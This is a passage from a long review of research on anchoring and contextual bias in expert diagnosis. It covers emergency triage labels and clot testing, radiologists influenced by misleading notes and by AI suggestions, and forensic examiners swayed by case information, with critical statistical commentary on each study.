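The finding on time to testing is weaker, because the gap before adjustment was only eight minutes and not statistically significant. In *The Hoofbeats of Zebras*, a doctor's commentary on the paper, Dinerstein points out that the wait for a test also depends on how busy the scanner is and who can take the patient there.

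The finding on clots diagnosed during the visit depends on very few cases. Among patients with no clot already on file, doctors found two clots in 4,219 labelled visits and 231 in 97,699 others. At the rate in the other visits, they would have found about ten in the labelled ones. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a shortfall of eight, but a few different diagnoses would have changed the result considerably.

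### Which patients got the label

In a summary for emergency doctors, Seth Walsh-Blackmore reports that 44% of patients whose notes named heart failure had been in hospital for it in the previous year, compared with 26% of the others. Fewer had a fast heartbeat (14% against 21%) or recent cancer (13% against 16%), both of which make a clot more likely. Fewer also had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (52% against 69%), a lung disease that causes breathlessness too. Nurses may be more likely to write "CHF" when the patient has no lung disease to explain the breathlessness.

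Adjusting for all this narrowed the gap in clot testing only from 5.2 to 4.6 points, and a smaller sample of closely matched patients gave similar results. The recorded differences therefore explain little of the gap, though unrecorded ones may explain more. The three missing items of the Wells score include the two worth the most points, which are signs of a clot in the leg and the doctor's judgement that a clot is at least as likely as any other explanation. A patient with two swollen legs who can't lie flat looks like a case of heart failure to both the nurse and the doctor. The nurse writes "CHF" and the doctor is less likely to order a clot test, but the note may not have influenced the doctor.

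Ly and colleagues also acknowledge that patients could be the source. Someone who tells the nurse "it's my heart again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing.

### What the later clots can settle

If the label carries information, doctors should use it. A flare-up of heart failure that is plain to see already explains a patient's breathlessness, so a clot is less likely and less testing is correct. The number of clots found during the visit can't show whether less testing was correct, because doctors who test less find fewer clots. Ly and colleagues therefore also counted every clot diagnosed within 30 days, assuming that a clot present at the visit would keep causing symptoms until someone found it.

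By that count, clots were about equally common in the two groups, with 43 among the labelled patients (1.0%) and 1,081 among the others (1.1%). The label appeared on the notes of 3.8% of patients with a clot and 4.1% of patients without one, which gives a rough likelihood ratio of 0.92. A doctor who knew nothing else about the patient should therefore have lowered the odds of a clot by about 8%. Because there were only 43 clots among labelled patients, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.25. On these figures the label was weak evidence against a clot, yet labelled patients were tested about a third less often.

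This counts against the rational reading but doesn't rule it out, because some of the later clots may have formed after the visit. The labelled patients had worse heart failure, which puts more people in hospital beds, where clots form more easily. With made-up numbers, 7 in 1,000 labelled patients might have had a clot on arrival and another 4 developed one within the month, while the figures for the other patients were 10 and 1. Both groups would total 11 in 1,000, and doctors would have been right to test the labelled patients somewhat less.

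Equal average risk also doesn't mean that equal numbers of patients should be tested. Doctors test when a patient's signs suggest a risk above some threshold, and one group can have as many clots as another but fewer that cause noticeable signs.

On the other hand, less testing may have meant that some clots were never discovered, including in patients who died. If so, the labelled patients' true risk was higher than 1.0%, and the case against the doctors is stronger.

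The 30-day count makes it hard to argue that the label was as informative as the doctors' findings during the visit suggest. They found clots five times as often in the unlabelled patients. If that difference reflected the real risk on arrival, nearly four in five of the labelled patients' clots would have had to form later, even if all the unlabelled patients' clots were already present.

According to F. Perry Wilson, a kidney specialist at Yale who reviewed the study, doctors found clots in about 0.6% of the 360 labelled patients they tested and 1.7% of the 13,886 others. If the label had simply made doctors too reluctant to test, the opposite should have happened, because the few labelled patients they did test would have been especially suspicious cases and a larger share of them would have had clots. The lower rate may be chance, since it comes from only two clots, or the label may have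 led doctors to test the wrong patients.

Doctors did not find most clots during the visit, whether or not the patient had the label. They diagnosed 95% of the labelled patients' clots after the visit, and 79% of the others'. If the two shares had been equal, doctors would have found about seven more clots during the visit, out of nearly 900 diagnosed late across both groups. Ly and colleagues agree that the label probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis overall. A late diagnosis could come the next morning on a ward or four weeks later at home, and the study did not measure whether the delay harmed anyone.

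### Whether to call it anchoring

The paper's definition of anchoring includes a failure to adjust to later information, and Dinerstein objects that nothing in the records shows such a failure. The researchers know what the nurse wrote and which tests the doctor ordered, but not what the doctor thought in between. Perry Wilson calls the pattern "classic anchoring bias" but concedes that the doctors may have either overlooked the possibility of a clot or considered it and judged it unlikely.

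Martínez and Martínez, who want the term "anchoring" used more strictly, suggest that researchers look at which tests doctors order. If doctors order tests that could support a suggested diagnosis and neglect tests for the alternatives, that would indicate confirmation bias. The veterans' records show a pattern close to this, with more BNP tests and fewer clot tests. Martínez and Martínez consider it an open question whether the triage labels on a hospital's screens act as neutral anchors or bring a particular disease to mind. The answer may affect the choice of remedy even if the result for the patient is the same.

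The paper says that the label "may have anchored" doctors. In UCLA Health's press release, *“Anchoring bias” can delay testing and diagnosis by physicians for deadly conditions*, Ly says more definitely that "anchoring bias can lead physicians astray" and make them miss dangerous conditions. The data support the paper's more cautious wording.

### How good first impressions are

How much weight a first impression deserves depends on how often it is right. Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025) tested first impressions in *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, a study of 444 patients with signs of infection at a hospital in Basel. After a short first look, before any blood results or scans, the senior doctor rated the chance of a bacterial infection from 0 to 10. The median rating was 8.2 for patients who turned out to have one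 and 2.3 for those with a viral infection.

The doctor would have rated a randomly chosen patient with a bacterial infection higher than a randomly chosen patient without one about 87% of the time. The figure for the best blood test was 76%. The experts who settled the final diagnoses did not see the ratings, but they worked from charts that the first impression may have influenced, so 87% could be somewhat too high.

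The same doctors were much worse at judging how likely patients were to die. They gave 82 patients more than a 50% chance of dying within 30 days, and 16 of them did. Those patients were at higher risk than the rest, so the early judgements were useful, but the doctors trusted them far too much.

Diagnoses made before patients reach the hospital are often right as well. *Diagnostic agreement between emergency medical service and emergency department physicians*, a 2024 study of 735 patients, found the ambulance service's preliminary diagnosis accurate in 79.5% of cases. If the hospital doctors knew that diagnosis and leaned towards it, the true figure is lower.

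*Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 515 patients whom a Swiss emergency department admitted to a medical ward. The researchers judged the first diagnosis wrong, missed or delayed in 52 of them (10.1%). They used the ward's diagnosis as the standard, so if ward doctors anchored on the emergency department's opinion, the first diagnoses would look more accurate than they were. The researchers acknowledge that the ward's diagnosis is not always correct.

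Doctors in that study had some sense of when a discrepancy was more likely. Each extra point of difficulty they reported, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with 42% higher odds of one. The odds were 70% lower when a specialist was involved, although specialists may have seen different kinds of cases.

### Letting chance choose

Researchers can get closer to an experiment when chance decides what a doctor faces. In *Thinking versus Doing*, Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026) studied workload this way at a San Francisco emergency department, where patients go to doctors more or less at random. They predicted how demanding each patient would be from information available before the doctor got involved, then added up the predictions for the doctor's other patients, so a patient's own illness couldn't affect the measure.

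In the busiest fifth of their time, doctors ordered 19% more of the common tests and 16% fewer of the rarer, more targeted ones than in the quietest fifth. They were also 28% more likely to admit a patient in the busiest tenth than in the quietest tenth. In the triage study, Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same doctor but did not adjust for how busy that doctor was. If nurses write different notes on crowded shifts, workload could have made the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

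Differences between nurses could stand in for random assignment. Suzuki (2024), in *Essays in Microeconomics*, used them to study a telephone advice line, where some nurses send callers to the emergency department more readily than others. A similar study of triage notes would compare patients who happened to see a nurse who often writes "CHF" with patients who saw one who seldom does.

The veterans' records probably include too few visits for a useful comparison between nurses who often use the label and nurses who rarely do. Suppose half the nurses labeled 8% of these patients and the other half labeled 1%. Even if the label caused the whole 4.6-point drop in testing, the two groups' testing rates would differ by only 0.3 points. A study of 108,000 visits would detect a difference that small about one time in three.

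A controlled trial would need far fewer patients. Ly and Song (2023), in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, their reply to a critical letter from Aberegg and Graham, agree that such experiments would be useful. Triage software could show the doctor the nurse's full note for a random half of the labelled patients and only the symptoms for the other half. The diagnosis of heart failure would stay in the medical record, and patients could still tell the doctor what they thought was wrong, so only the note would differ. About 730 patients in each half would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a 4.6-point difference. The veterans' hospitals saw roughly 550 such patients a year, so the trial would take less than three years.

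## Radiologists, misleading notes and advice from AI

Radiologists usually read an image along with a note from the doctor who ordered it, often with an earlier report, and increasingly with the output of an AI program. Researchers can change any of these while keeping the image the same, so the results can't be due to differences between patients, as they might be in the triage records.

### Looking at an abnormality and dismissing it

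Fawver and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes while they read images with accurate or misleading case notes. The misleading notes cut diagnostic accuracy by about 40%. In most errors, the radiologist had looked at the abnormality for more than a second.

Researchers who track eye movements use viewing time to work out why a reader missed an abnormality. If the eyes never reached it, the search failed. If they rested on it only briefly, the reader probably didn't recognise it as unusual. If they rested on it for about a second or more, researchers assume that the reader noticed it, considered it and decided it was harmless. By this measure, the misleading notes mostly affected readers' judgement and did not simply send them to look elsewhere.

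Anchoring on an interpretation would produce this pattern, but viewing time is only indirect evidence of it. A radiologist who looks at a shadow for two seconds may see a possible tumour and dismiss it, or may see only a rib. Faint abnormalities also attract long looks whatever the note suggests. The drop in accuracy shows that the notes did harm, but the viewing times only narrow down the possible explanations.

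Prior information may also change how visible an abnormality is. Hayden Schill and colleagues tested this by showing mammograms (breast X-rays) to 34 radiologists, according to Health Imaging's *'Visual hindsight bias'*. They cite earlier evidence that knowing what an image contains improves perception of it as well as influencing the decision. If so, seeing and judging are harder to separate than a one-second rule implies.

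Wrong output from AI can disrupt how readers search an image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking experiment on cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of them without AI and 39% with it. Readers using the AI looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 with a missed cancer and 14 with a false alarm (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

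False alarms had a much smaller effect on looking. *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, gives an average fixation of 0.54 seconds with the AI's false alarms and 0.56 seconds without AI.

A misleading note gives the radiologist a diagnosis to fit the image to, whereas an AI that marks nothing suggests that there is nothing to find. It makes sense to look less carefully at unmarked areas if the AI seldom misses a cancer, but the researchers had chosen many cases in which it missed one.

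### A random number from a "colleague"

Earlier results can influence a reader too. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, showed 12 radiologists a random, computer-generated number between 0 and 100 before each mammogram and described it as another radiologist's estimate of the chance of cancer. The radiologists gave their own estimate before seeing the image, looked at the mammogram for between 0.2 and 60 seconds, and gave a final estimate. Half the mammograms showed cancer.

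In a second experiment with 15 other radiologists, the number was blank in half the trials. Without a number, a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one without cancer 71% of the time. With the random number, this happened 48% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. The figure was 46% in the first experiment, where every mammogram came with a number.

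Branch and colleagues conclude that the number overrode the evidence in the image. Some of their support for this is weak. The first estimates followed the number closely, with a correlation of 0.68, but the radiologists had no other information at that point. People with high first estimates also tended to adjust downwards, and those with low ones upwards. People who ignored the number and judged only by the image would show the same pattern, because the adjustment is the final estimate minus the first.

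The drop from 71% to 48% is better evidence, but simply trusting the numbers could explain much of it. Suppose a reader takes each number at face value as the starting odds, then uses Bayes' rule to update them with what the image shows. If the reader is as good at reading images as these radiologists were without a number, and the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve, random numbers would cut the score from 71% to about 59%. The 48% comes from only 90 readings, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 60%. The similar result in the first experiment makes it more likely that the radiologists also gave the image too little weight.

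The radiologists had only 12 trials each, so they had little chance to discover that the numbers were useless. Branch and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a proof of principle that probably overstates the effect in ordinary practice. They also suggest hiding the first opinion from the doctor giving a second one. This would make sense even without anchoring, because a second opinion that partly repeats the first adds less information.

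### Notes that are usually right

Most notes give readers relevant information. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 studies in which the same people read the same tests with and without clinical information. The information improved accuracy overall and did not significantly reduce it in any study.

The gain was smaller in the ten studies that used real clinical information than in the six that used information the researchers had made up. Researchers can make an invented history fit the diagnosis neatly, while real notes may be vague or mistaken, so the smaller gain is probably the better guide to everyday practice.

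Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, reached a similar conclusion from 20 studies, most of only moderate quality. Several of the studies show that notes can help and mislead in the same way. In a 1981 experiment by Doubilet and Herman, a history that hinted at the abnormality raised the share of abnormalities that readers found from 38% to 84%. Readers also made nine false alarms, all of which matched something in the history. In another study, three of five CT reports became less accurate when the radiologist saw a request with wrong information.

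These reviews don't contradict Fawver and colleagues, who deliberately chose misleading notes. If, to use invented figures, true notes raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and false ones lowered it by 40, notes would help on average as long as fewer than one in five was false. An experiment with only misleading notes measures the loss in accuracy, but a hospital deciding whether to show notes to radiologists also needs to know how often the notes are wrong.

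One study in the newer review also tested whether it matters if readers get the patient's history before or after seeing the image. In 1994, Berbaum and colleagues had nine readers interpret 64 children's X-rays three times, about four months apart. Accuracy, on the same measure as in the random-number experiment, was 67.5% without a history, 69.3% when readers got the history after inspecting the image, and 74.5% when they got it before.

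Readers who got the history only after a first reading were less accurate than those who got it early, even though both groups ended up with the same information. They may have anchored on their first reading, or they may not have searched the image again, since a history is most useful when it tells a reader where to look.

### AI before or after the first reading

Software can hide an AI's result until the reader has given an answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight answered first, then saw the results and could change their answers.

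The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and the screen showed a red flag if the score was 60% or higher. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% of those who gave their own answer first. The difference is modest and uncertain (p = 0.07).

Fogliato and colleagues also compared findings just above and just below the 60% threshold. A finding scored 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one scored 59%, so the flag adds almost no information for a reader who has seen the score.

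| AI's confidence score | Reported by those who saw the AI first | Reported by those who answered first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |
| Difference | 28 points | 15 points |

The second group's 15-point jump can't have been caused mostly by the flag, because these radiologists hardly changed their answers after seeing it. The findings above the line may simply have been easier to see in these 40 images. The remaining 13 points are a better estimate of the flag's influence, and good evidence that some radiologists gave it more weight than it deserved. The researchers' fuller statistical analysis also gives a gap of 13 points.

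For findings that needed urgent care, showing the AI first made almost no difference. Radiologists reported 67% of flagged findings in one group and 65% in the other. For less serious findings, they reported 76% and 65%. They may have looked harder when more was at stake.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including only about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues use "anchoring" for the AI's influence on the radiologists who saw its advice first, but the other group's reluctance to revise is closer to anchoring on a first interpretation.

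Whether they should have revised more depends on the type of disagreement. The standard for a correct answer was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, by which 91 of each reader's 1,320 possible findings were present. The published rates allow a rough check:

- Readers who answered first left out about 50 of the AI's flagged findings each. They missed only about 15 real findings in total, so at least two thirds of the flags they rejected were wrong.
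- They also reported about 94 findings each that the AI had not flagged. The AI missed only about 16 real findings, so at least four in five of these reports were wrong.

The eight radiologists were therefore usually right to reject the AI's extra flags. They were usually wrong to keep findings that the AI had not flagged, yet they dropped only 18 of roughly 770. They also added 47 findings that the AI had flagged. By this standard, they revised too little where the AI's evidence was strongest.

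This is some of the better evidence that experts hold on to a first reading, but the standard for judging those readings is imperfect. The researchers deliberately chose images on which radiologists had disagreed, so a finding that four out of ten had reported counted as absent. The readers also could not check how reliable the AI was when it did not flag a finding, and their answers did not affect a real animal.

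Overall accuracy was 91% for readers who saw the AI first, 90% for those who answered first, and 94% for the AI alone. For the findings on which experts were most likely to agree, seeing the AI first raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right but lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong. Readers found the AI useful for 36% of images when they saw it first, compared with 17% when they answered first.

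### Giving up a correct reading

Wrong advice from AI can have a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Accuracy dropped sharply at every level of expertise when the suggested category was wrong, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023).

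A 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, varied when radiologists received the advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps showing which parts of the image most influenced it. The sessions were at least a month apart. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists.

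When readers saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they saw it after making their own reading, they changed a correct first reading to match it in 61 of 180 cases (34%). The researchers call the first result automation bias (a tendency to favour advice from a machine) and the second anchoring.

The second label has nearly the opposite of its usual meaning, which *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 review, also follows. In these 61 cases, readers gave up their first diagnosis because of new information, which if anything resembles recency. Readers who anchored firmly on their own first reading would have scored zero on this measure.

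To find anchoring in the usual sense, the researchers would need to count the opposite error, in which a reader first chooses the wrong category and keeps it even though the AI suggests the right one. Reporting both counts would show whether readers changed their minds too easily in general or only trusted the AI too much.

The order may have made a difference even though the figures of 65 and 61 are similar. The first count can include cases in which a reader would have chosen the wrong category without help, because neighbouring categories are easy to confuse, while the second includes only changes away from a correct answer. The raw figures may therefore understate the AI's influence when it came second.

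Heatmaps seemed to help, with the counts falling to 32 and 31 of 180. But every reader saw the heatmaps in the last session, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice or growing suspicion of the AI could explain some of the fall. The improvements also look smaller in the published odds ratios, 0.56 and 0.61 after adjustment, than in the raw counts, which give about 0.38 and 0.41. A group that read the images a third time without heatmaps would have shown how much the heatmaps contributed.

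The least experienced readers followed wrong advice that came first in 42% of cases, compared with 30% for the most experienced, but each level of experience had only two readers. The researchers also altered far more recommendations than a working system would get wrong, so the figures don't predict how often errors would occur in practice.

### Anchoring or trust

Radiologists who followed the altered advice may have had good reason to. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) argues that people should treat an AI's answer as a prior, a starting belief to weigh against other evidence, and that using information that turns out to be wrong is not in itself a bias.

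Collins criticises experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match, but its accuracy in the main task was about 60%. Workers who followed its mistakes did worse than people without AI, and the researchers called this anchoring bias. Under Bayes' rule, however, an answer from an 85% accurate adviser has odds of 5.7 to 1 of being right. If a worker whose own judgement is right 60% of the time disagrees, the odds fall by a factor of 1.5 to 3.8 to 1, so the AI's answer still has a 79% chance of being right.

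Collins also points out that whatever made workers less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers made them less likely to follow its right ones. Fogliato and colleagues found the same trade-off among experts. Collins thinks the more common problem is that people rely on AI too little, citing a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Both groups of veterinary radiologists scored below the AI, which fits this pattern.

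The argument is convincing against experiments that only count how often people follow bad advice, but it doesn't cover every design. If two groups end up with the same image and the same AI result, trust in the AI can't explain why the order in which they saw them changes their answers. Trust also doesn't easily explain the jump at the 60% flag, since readers could see the score.

Researchers could separate trust from anchoring more cleanly by varying how much trust the advice deserves. They could truthfully tell some radiologists that their AI is right 95% of the time and others that theirs is right 60% of the time. Radiologists who use advice sensibly would follow the second AI much less. A third group would see numbers they knew were random, like those on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel.

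When experts give estimates on a continuous scale, researchers can calculate how much weight the advice should have had. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct independent judgement and followed wrong advice. Some of those answers might have changed on a second reading anyway. The experts moved their estimates towards the AI's, and moved them further under time pressure.

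Aubreville treats this movement as moderate anchoring on the AI, but an expert should move towards useful advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pathologist's estimates are typically off by 20 points and the AI's by 10, and that their errors are unrelated. The most accurate combination weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error, which gives the AI 80% of the weight:

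weight on the AI = 20² ÷ (20² + 10²) = 0.8

If the pathologist estimates 40% and the AI 60%, the best answer is 56%. A pathologist who settles on 50% has moved towards the AI's estimate, but not far enough. Time pressure also makes the pathologist's own estimate less reliable, so relying more on the AI may be right. If researchers had each expert's unaided estimates and the correct percentages, they could compare the weight experts gave the AI with the weight that would have produced the most accurate estimates, and check whether the gap is larger when experts see the AI's estimate first.

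## Forensic examiners and what they are told about a case

Like a radiologist who has seen an AI's advice, a fingerprint examiner who knows that the suspect confessed still has to judge the evidence. The examiner compares a latent print, the often smudged mark that a finger leaves at a crime scene, with a clean reference print from a known person. In most experiments on forensic examiners, researchers keep the trace the same and change what the examiners are told about the case.

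### Five examiners and prints they had already matched

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested within the next year without knowing when. A colleague then asked each to examine a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, linking an innocent man to the attack.

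In fact, each expert received a different pair, which that expert had declared a match in a real case in 2000. The researchers told the experts to ignore the background and judge only the prints, with no time limit. One expert again called the prints a match, three now called them a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Some examiners would have changed their answer even without the story. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) report that examiners who see the same prints again reach a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, at least four of the five experts would change their answer in about one such experiment in 2,000. But the 10% comes from other prints, and Dror and colleagues had no control group that re-examined its old matches without the story. Two other experienced examiners did check all five pairs without it, and both called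 every pair a match. That makes it less likely that the prints were doubtful, although the two may have guessed the answer from being asked to verify a match.

Four of the five examiners abandoned their own first reading, which they probably didn't remember, for an account that someone else gave them. The result therefore doesn't show that experts cling to a first interpretation, since an examiner anchored on the reading from 2000 would have said "match" again.

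It was reasonable for the experts to believe the story they were told, since an FBI admission that a pair was a false match would be much stronger evidence than anything in a smudged print. But their task was to report only what the prints showed, and most of them couldn't set the story aside.

In a follow-up to the Madrid experiment, Dror and Charlton used more ordinary case information. According to slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, they gave six examiners eight sets of prints each. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) reports that examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a confirmed alibi. If all 48 readings came with such information, 17% is about eight changes, compared with about five expected at the 10%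 rate. Chance could easily produce that gap, so the follow-up is much weaker evidence than the Madrid experiment.

### A DNA mixture without the case story

When a sample contains DNA from several people, an analyst has to work out which parts could have come from whom. In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) used a sample from a gang rape in the US state of Georgia. One attacker had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, and the men denied taking part. State law required the prosecution to have evidence backing up his testimony. The original analysts concluded that one of the men, suspect 3, "cannot be excluded" as a source of the DNA, which supplied that evidence.

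The researchers gave the same data to 17 analysts at another accredited laboratory, who had an average of about nine years' experience. They received the technical details, such as DNA concentration, and the profiles of the victim and three suspects, but were told nothing about the plea deal. Twelve excluded suspect 3, four called the result inconclusive and one agreed with the original analysts. One sentence of the paper gives 14 exclusions, but only 12 fits the total of 17.

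The disagreement among the 17 examiners is the firmer finding. They worked in the same laboratory under the same guidelines but gave three different answers. Dror and Hampikian also cite work by Butler, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who sent identical mixture data to many laboratories. The laboratories' estimates of the chance that a random person would fit the mixture ranged from 1 in 434,600 to 1 in 1.18 quadrillion, a more than two-billion-fold difference.

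The evidence that the plea deal influenced the original analysts is weaker. Nobody assigned analysts at random to hear the story, and the original analysts may have followed different guidelines. The researchers also picked a single case, so an unusual original reading could explain the contrast. Dror and Hampikian write only that the story "appears to have influenced" the interpretation. The 2025 paper on facial recognition is less careful and describes the result as if analysts had formed different opinions because they knew about the plea deal.

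### One skeleton and three descriptions

In *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Anthropology*, Nakhaeizadeh, Morgan and Dror (2014) asked 41 participants to judge a person's sex, ancestry and age at death from a skeleton whose skull and pelvis were not clearly male or female. They divided the participants "semi-randomly" into a group that heard a description of a male, one that heard a description of a female and a control group that heard nothing.

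The age and ancestry results in the table come from two bone specialists who reviewed the experiment, Killgrove and Atkin (2014), in *Are Osteologists’ Demographic Assessments Biased by Outside Context?*

| Participants' answer | Told male, 25–30, Caucasian | Told nothing | Told female, 50–55, Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 72% | 31% | 0% |
| Female | 14% | 69% | 100% |
| Sex undetermined | 14% | 0% | 0% |
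| Aged 35 or under | 11 of 14 | 7 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Aged 36–45 | 3 of 14 | 5 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Aged 46 or over | 0 of 14 | 1 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Caucasian | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The skeleton came from an archaeological collection in England, whose records list it as a probable female aged 36 to 45. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 72% and 0%. The differences from the control group are less certain, because each group had only about 14 people.

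Ancestry seems to have been easier to read, since everyone in the control group answered "Caucasian". The false description still moved half of its group away from that answer, with 29% answering "Asian" and 21% unsure. Olson (2014), in *Cognitive Bias and Forensic Anthropology*, gives 50% for "Asian", perhaps by counting everyone who did not answer "Caucasian".

Killgrove and Atkin have several objections to the study. Students outnumbered professionals by two to one overall and three to one in the control group. Participants couldn't answer "probable female", the description in the collection's own records. They also believed the skeleton came from a forensic case, which matters because some methods for judging age and sex depend on the population a person came from. The study's researchers asked participants how confident they were but did not publish the answers.

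Atkin also points out that the description of the person's sex included a DNA result. DNA is a better guide to sex than an ambiguous skeleton. Suppose, using invented figures, that the bones alone make a female twice as likely as a male, and that a DNA result of "male" favours a male by 99 to 1. The odds for a male are then about 50 to 1, and a careful reader would say "male". By that standard, the 28% who did not say "male" gave the description too little weight. The experiment shows that people who have seen such a result no longer judge the bones independently, but it does not show that they reason badly.

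### Forensic pathologists and the death of a child

Forensic pathologists examine bodies to establish how people died. In the United States they also rule on the manner of death, such as accident or homicide. In *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions*, Dror, Melinek and colleagues (2021) used two methods to study these rulings.

The researchers began with Nevada death certificates from 2009 to 2019 for Black and White children under six. Among deaths ruled either accident or homicide, the ruling was homicide for 36% of the Black children and 24% of the White children. The difference was barely statistically significant (odds ratio 1.81, plausible range 1.01 to 3.25). The researchers acknowledge that Black children may in fact have died by homicide more often. They report a sample of 1,024, but their percentages and the width of that range fit better if 1,024 is the total number of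 deaths, of which about 240 were accidents or homicides.

Researchers emailed 713 members of the National Association of Medical Examiners, the main professional body for forensic pathologists in the US, and 133 took part in an experiment. Each read about a three-and-a-half-year-old child who died with a fractured skull and bleeding around the brain. Half, chosen at random, read that the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend. The others read that the child was White and in the care of a grandmother. The medical findings were the same in both versions.

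| Ruling | Black child, mother's boyfriend | White child, grandmother |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 23 (35%) | 9 (13%) |
| Accident | 4 (6%) | 19 (28%) |
| Undetermined | 38 (58%) | 40 (59%) |

The researchers report an odds ratio of 12.14, which excludes the 78 pathologists who answered "undetermined". Including them, the odds of a homicide ruling were about 3.6 times as high for the Black child with the boyfriend. Kukucka, one of the researchers, wrote in the magazine *For the Defense* that "undetermined" was the most justifiable answer. Most pathologists gave that answer, whichever description they read.

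Because the child's race and the caretaker changed together, nobody can tell which one mattered. The researchers acknowledge this but treat both as irrelevant to the ruling. That is easier to defend for race than for the caretaker. If mothers' boyfriends kill small children more often than grandmothers do, who was looking after the child is some evidence about how the child died. A pathologist who used that evidence might be reasoning correctly about the probability of homicide, but the opinion given to the court would rest partly on a statistic about boyfriends.

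The paper by Dror, Melinek and colleagues caused a serious dispute. In a commentary, Peterson, Arnall and Avedschmidt (2021) complained that the researchers had bypassed the association's procedure for surveys, which exists to make samples complete and unbiased. Gill, Pinneri and colleagues (2021) published a further letter from the association. Dror, Melinek and colleagues replied that their experiment tested whether irrelevant information in general affects rulings, not whether race does.

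The sampling complaint has some force, because the response rate was 19% and pathologists who answer such an email may differ from those who don't. This affects how far the result applies to other pathologists, but it can't explain the difference between the two randomly assigned groups.

According to Dror's presentation to the National Academies, *Cognitive bias*, the association also tried to have the paper retracted and complained to Dror's university that the research was deceptive. Dror reports that an additional statistical reviewer confirmed the analysis and that the university dismissed the complaint. This is one side's account, but the reported odds ratio does match the published figures.

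Criminal Legal News' *Medical Examiners’ Biased Manner of Death Determinations Sending Innocent People to Prison* describes a later experiment in which medical examiners read identical autopsy reports. Some also received a police report suggesting suicide and others one suggesting homicide, and their rulings mostly matched the police report they were given. This raises the same difficulty, since detectives at the scene may know things that the body doesn't show.

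### How often effects appear

*Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (Cooper and Meterko, 2019) reviewed 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines. Eleven concerned fingerprints, and each of the other disciplines had one to three. The participants in 22 of the 29 studies were working examiners, trainees, or a mixture of examiners and students.

The reviewers found evidence of bias among examiners and trainees in nine studies that gave them information about the suspect or the crime, another four on how examiners use reference samples, and four on the effect of knowing an earlier examiner's decision. They judged two of the 29 studies too flawed to provide useful evidence. Both reviewers worked for the Innocence Project, a US organisation that tries to free wrongly convicted people.

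Researchers disagree about the quality of studies on how case information affects forensic examiners. Curley, Munro and Lages (2020), in *An inconvenient truth*, criticised the studies for small samples, poorly matched groups and participants who may have guessed what was being tested. Kukucka (2020), in *People who live in ivory towers shouldn’t throw stones*, replied that only one study critically failed to hide its purpose from participants, and that in several the examiners did not know they were in a study. He also noted that many studies compared each examiner's judgments with their own under different conditions, so the groups could not differ.

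Kukucka also argued that samples had grown over time. In their *Author response* (2020), Curley, Munro and Lages showed that this trend was no longer significant without one study of 192 participants. They also quoted the review's statement that none of the studies described their method of randomisation.

The critics are right that the samples are small. Studies of practitioners averaged about 37 participants. An experiment that splits that many people into two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of about 0.95, which is large. Studies this small mostly miss modest effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find. Comparing examiners with themselves helps only if their answers would otherwise have stayed the same, and examiners sometimes change their answers anyway.

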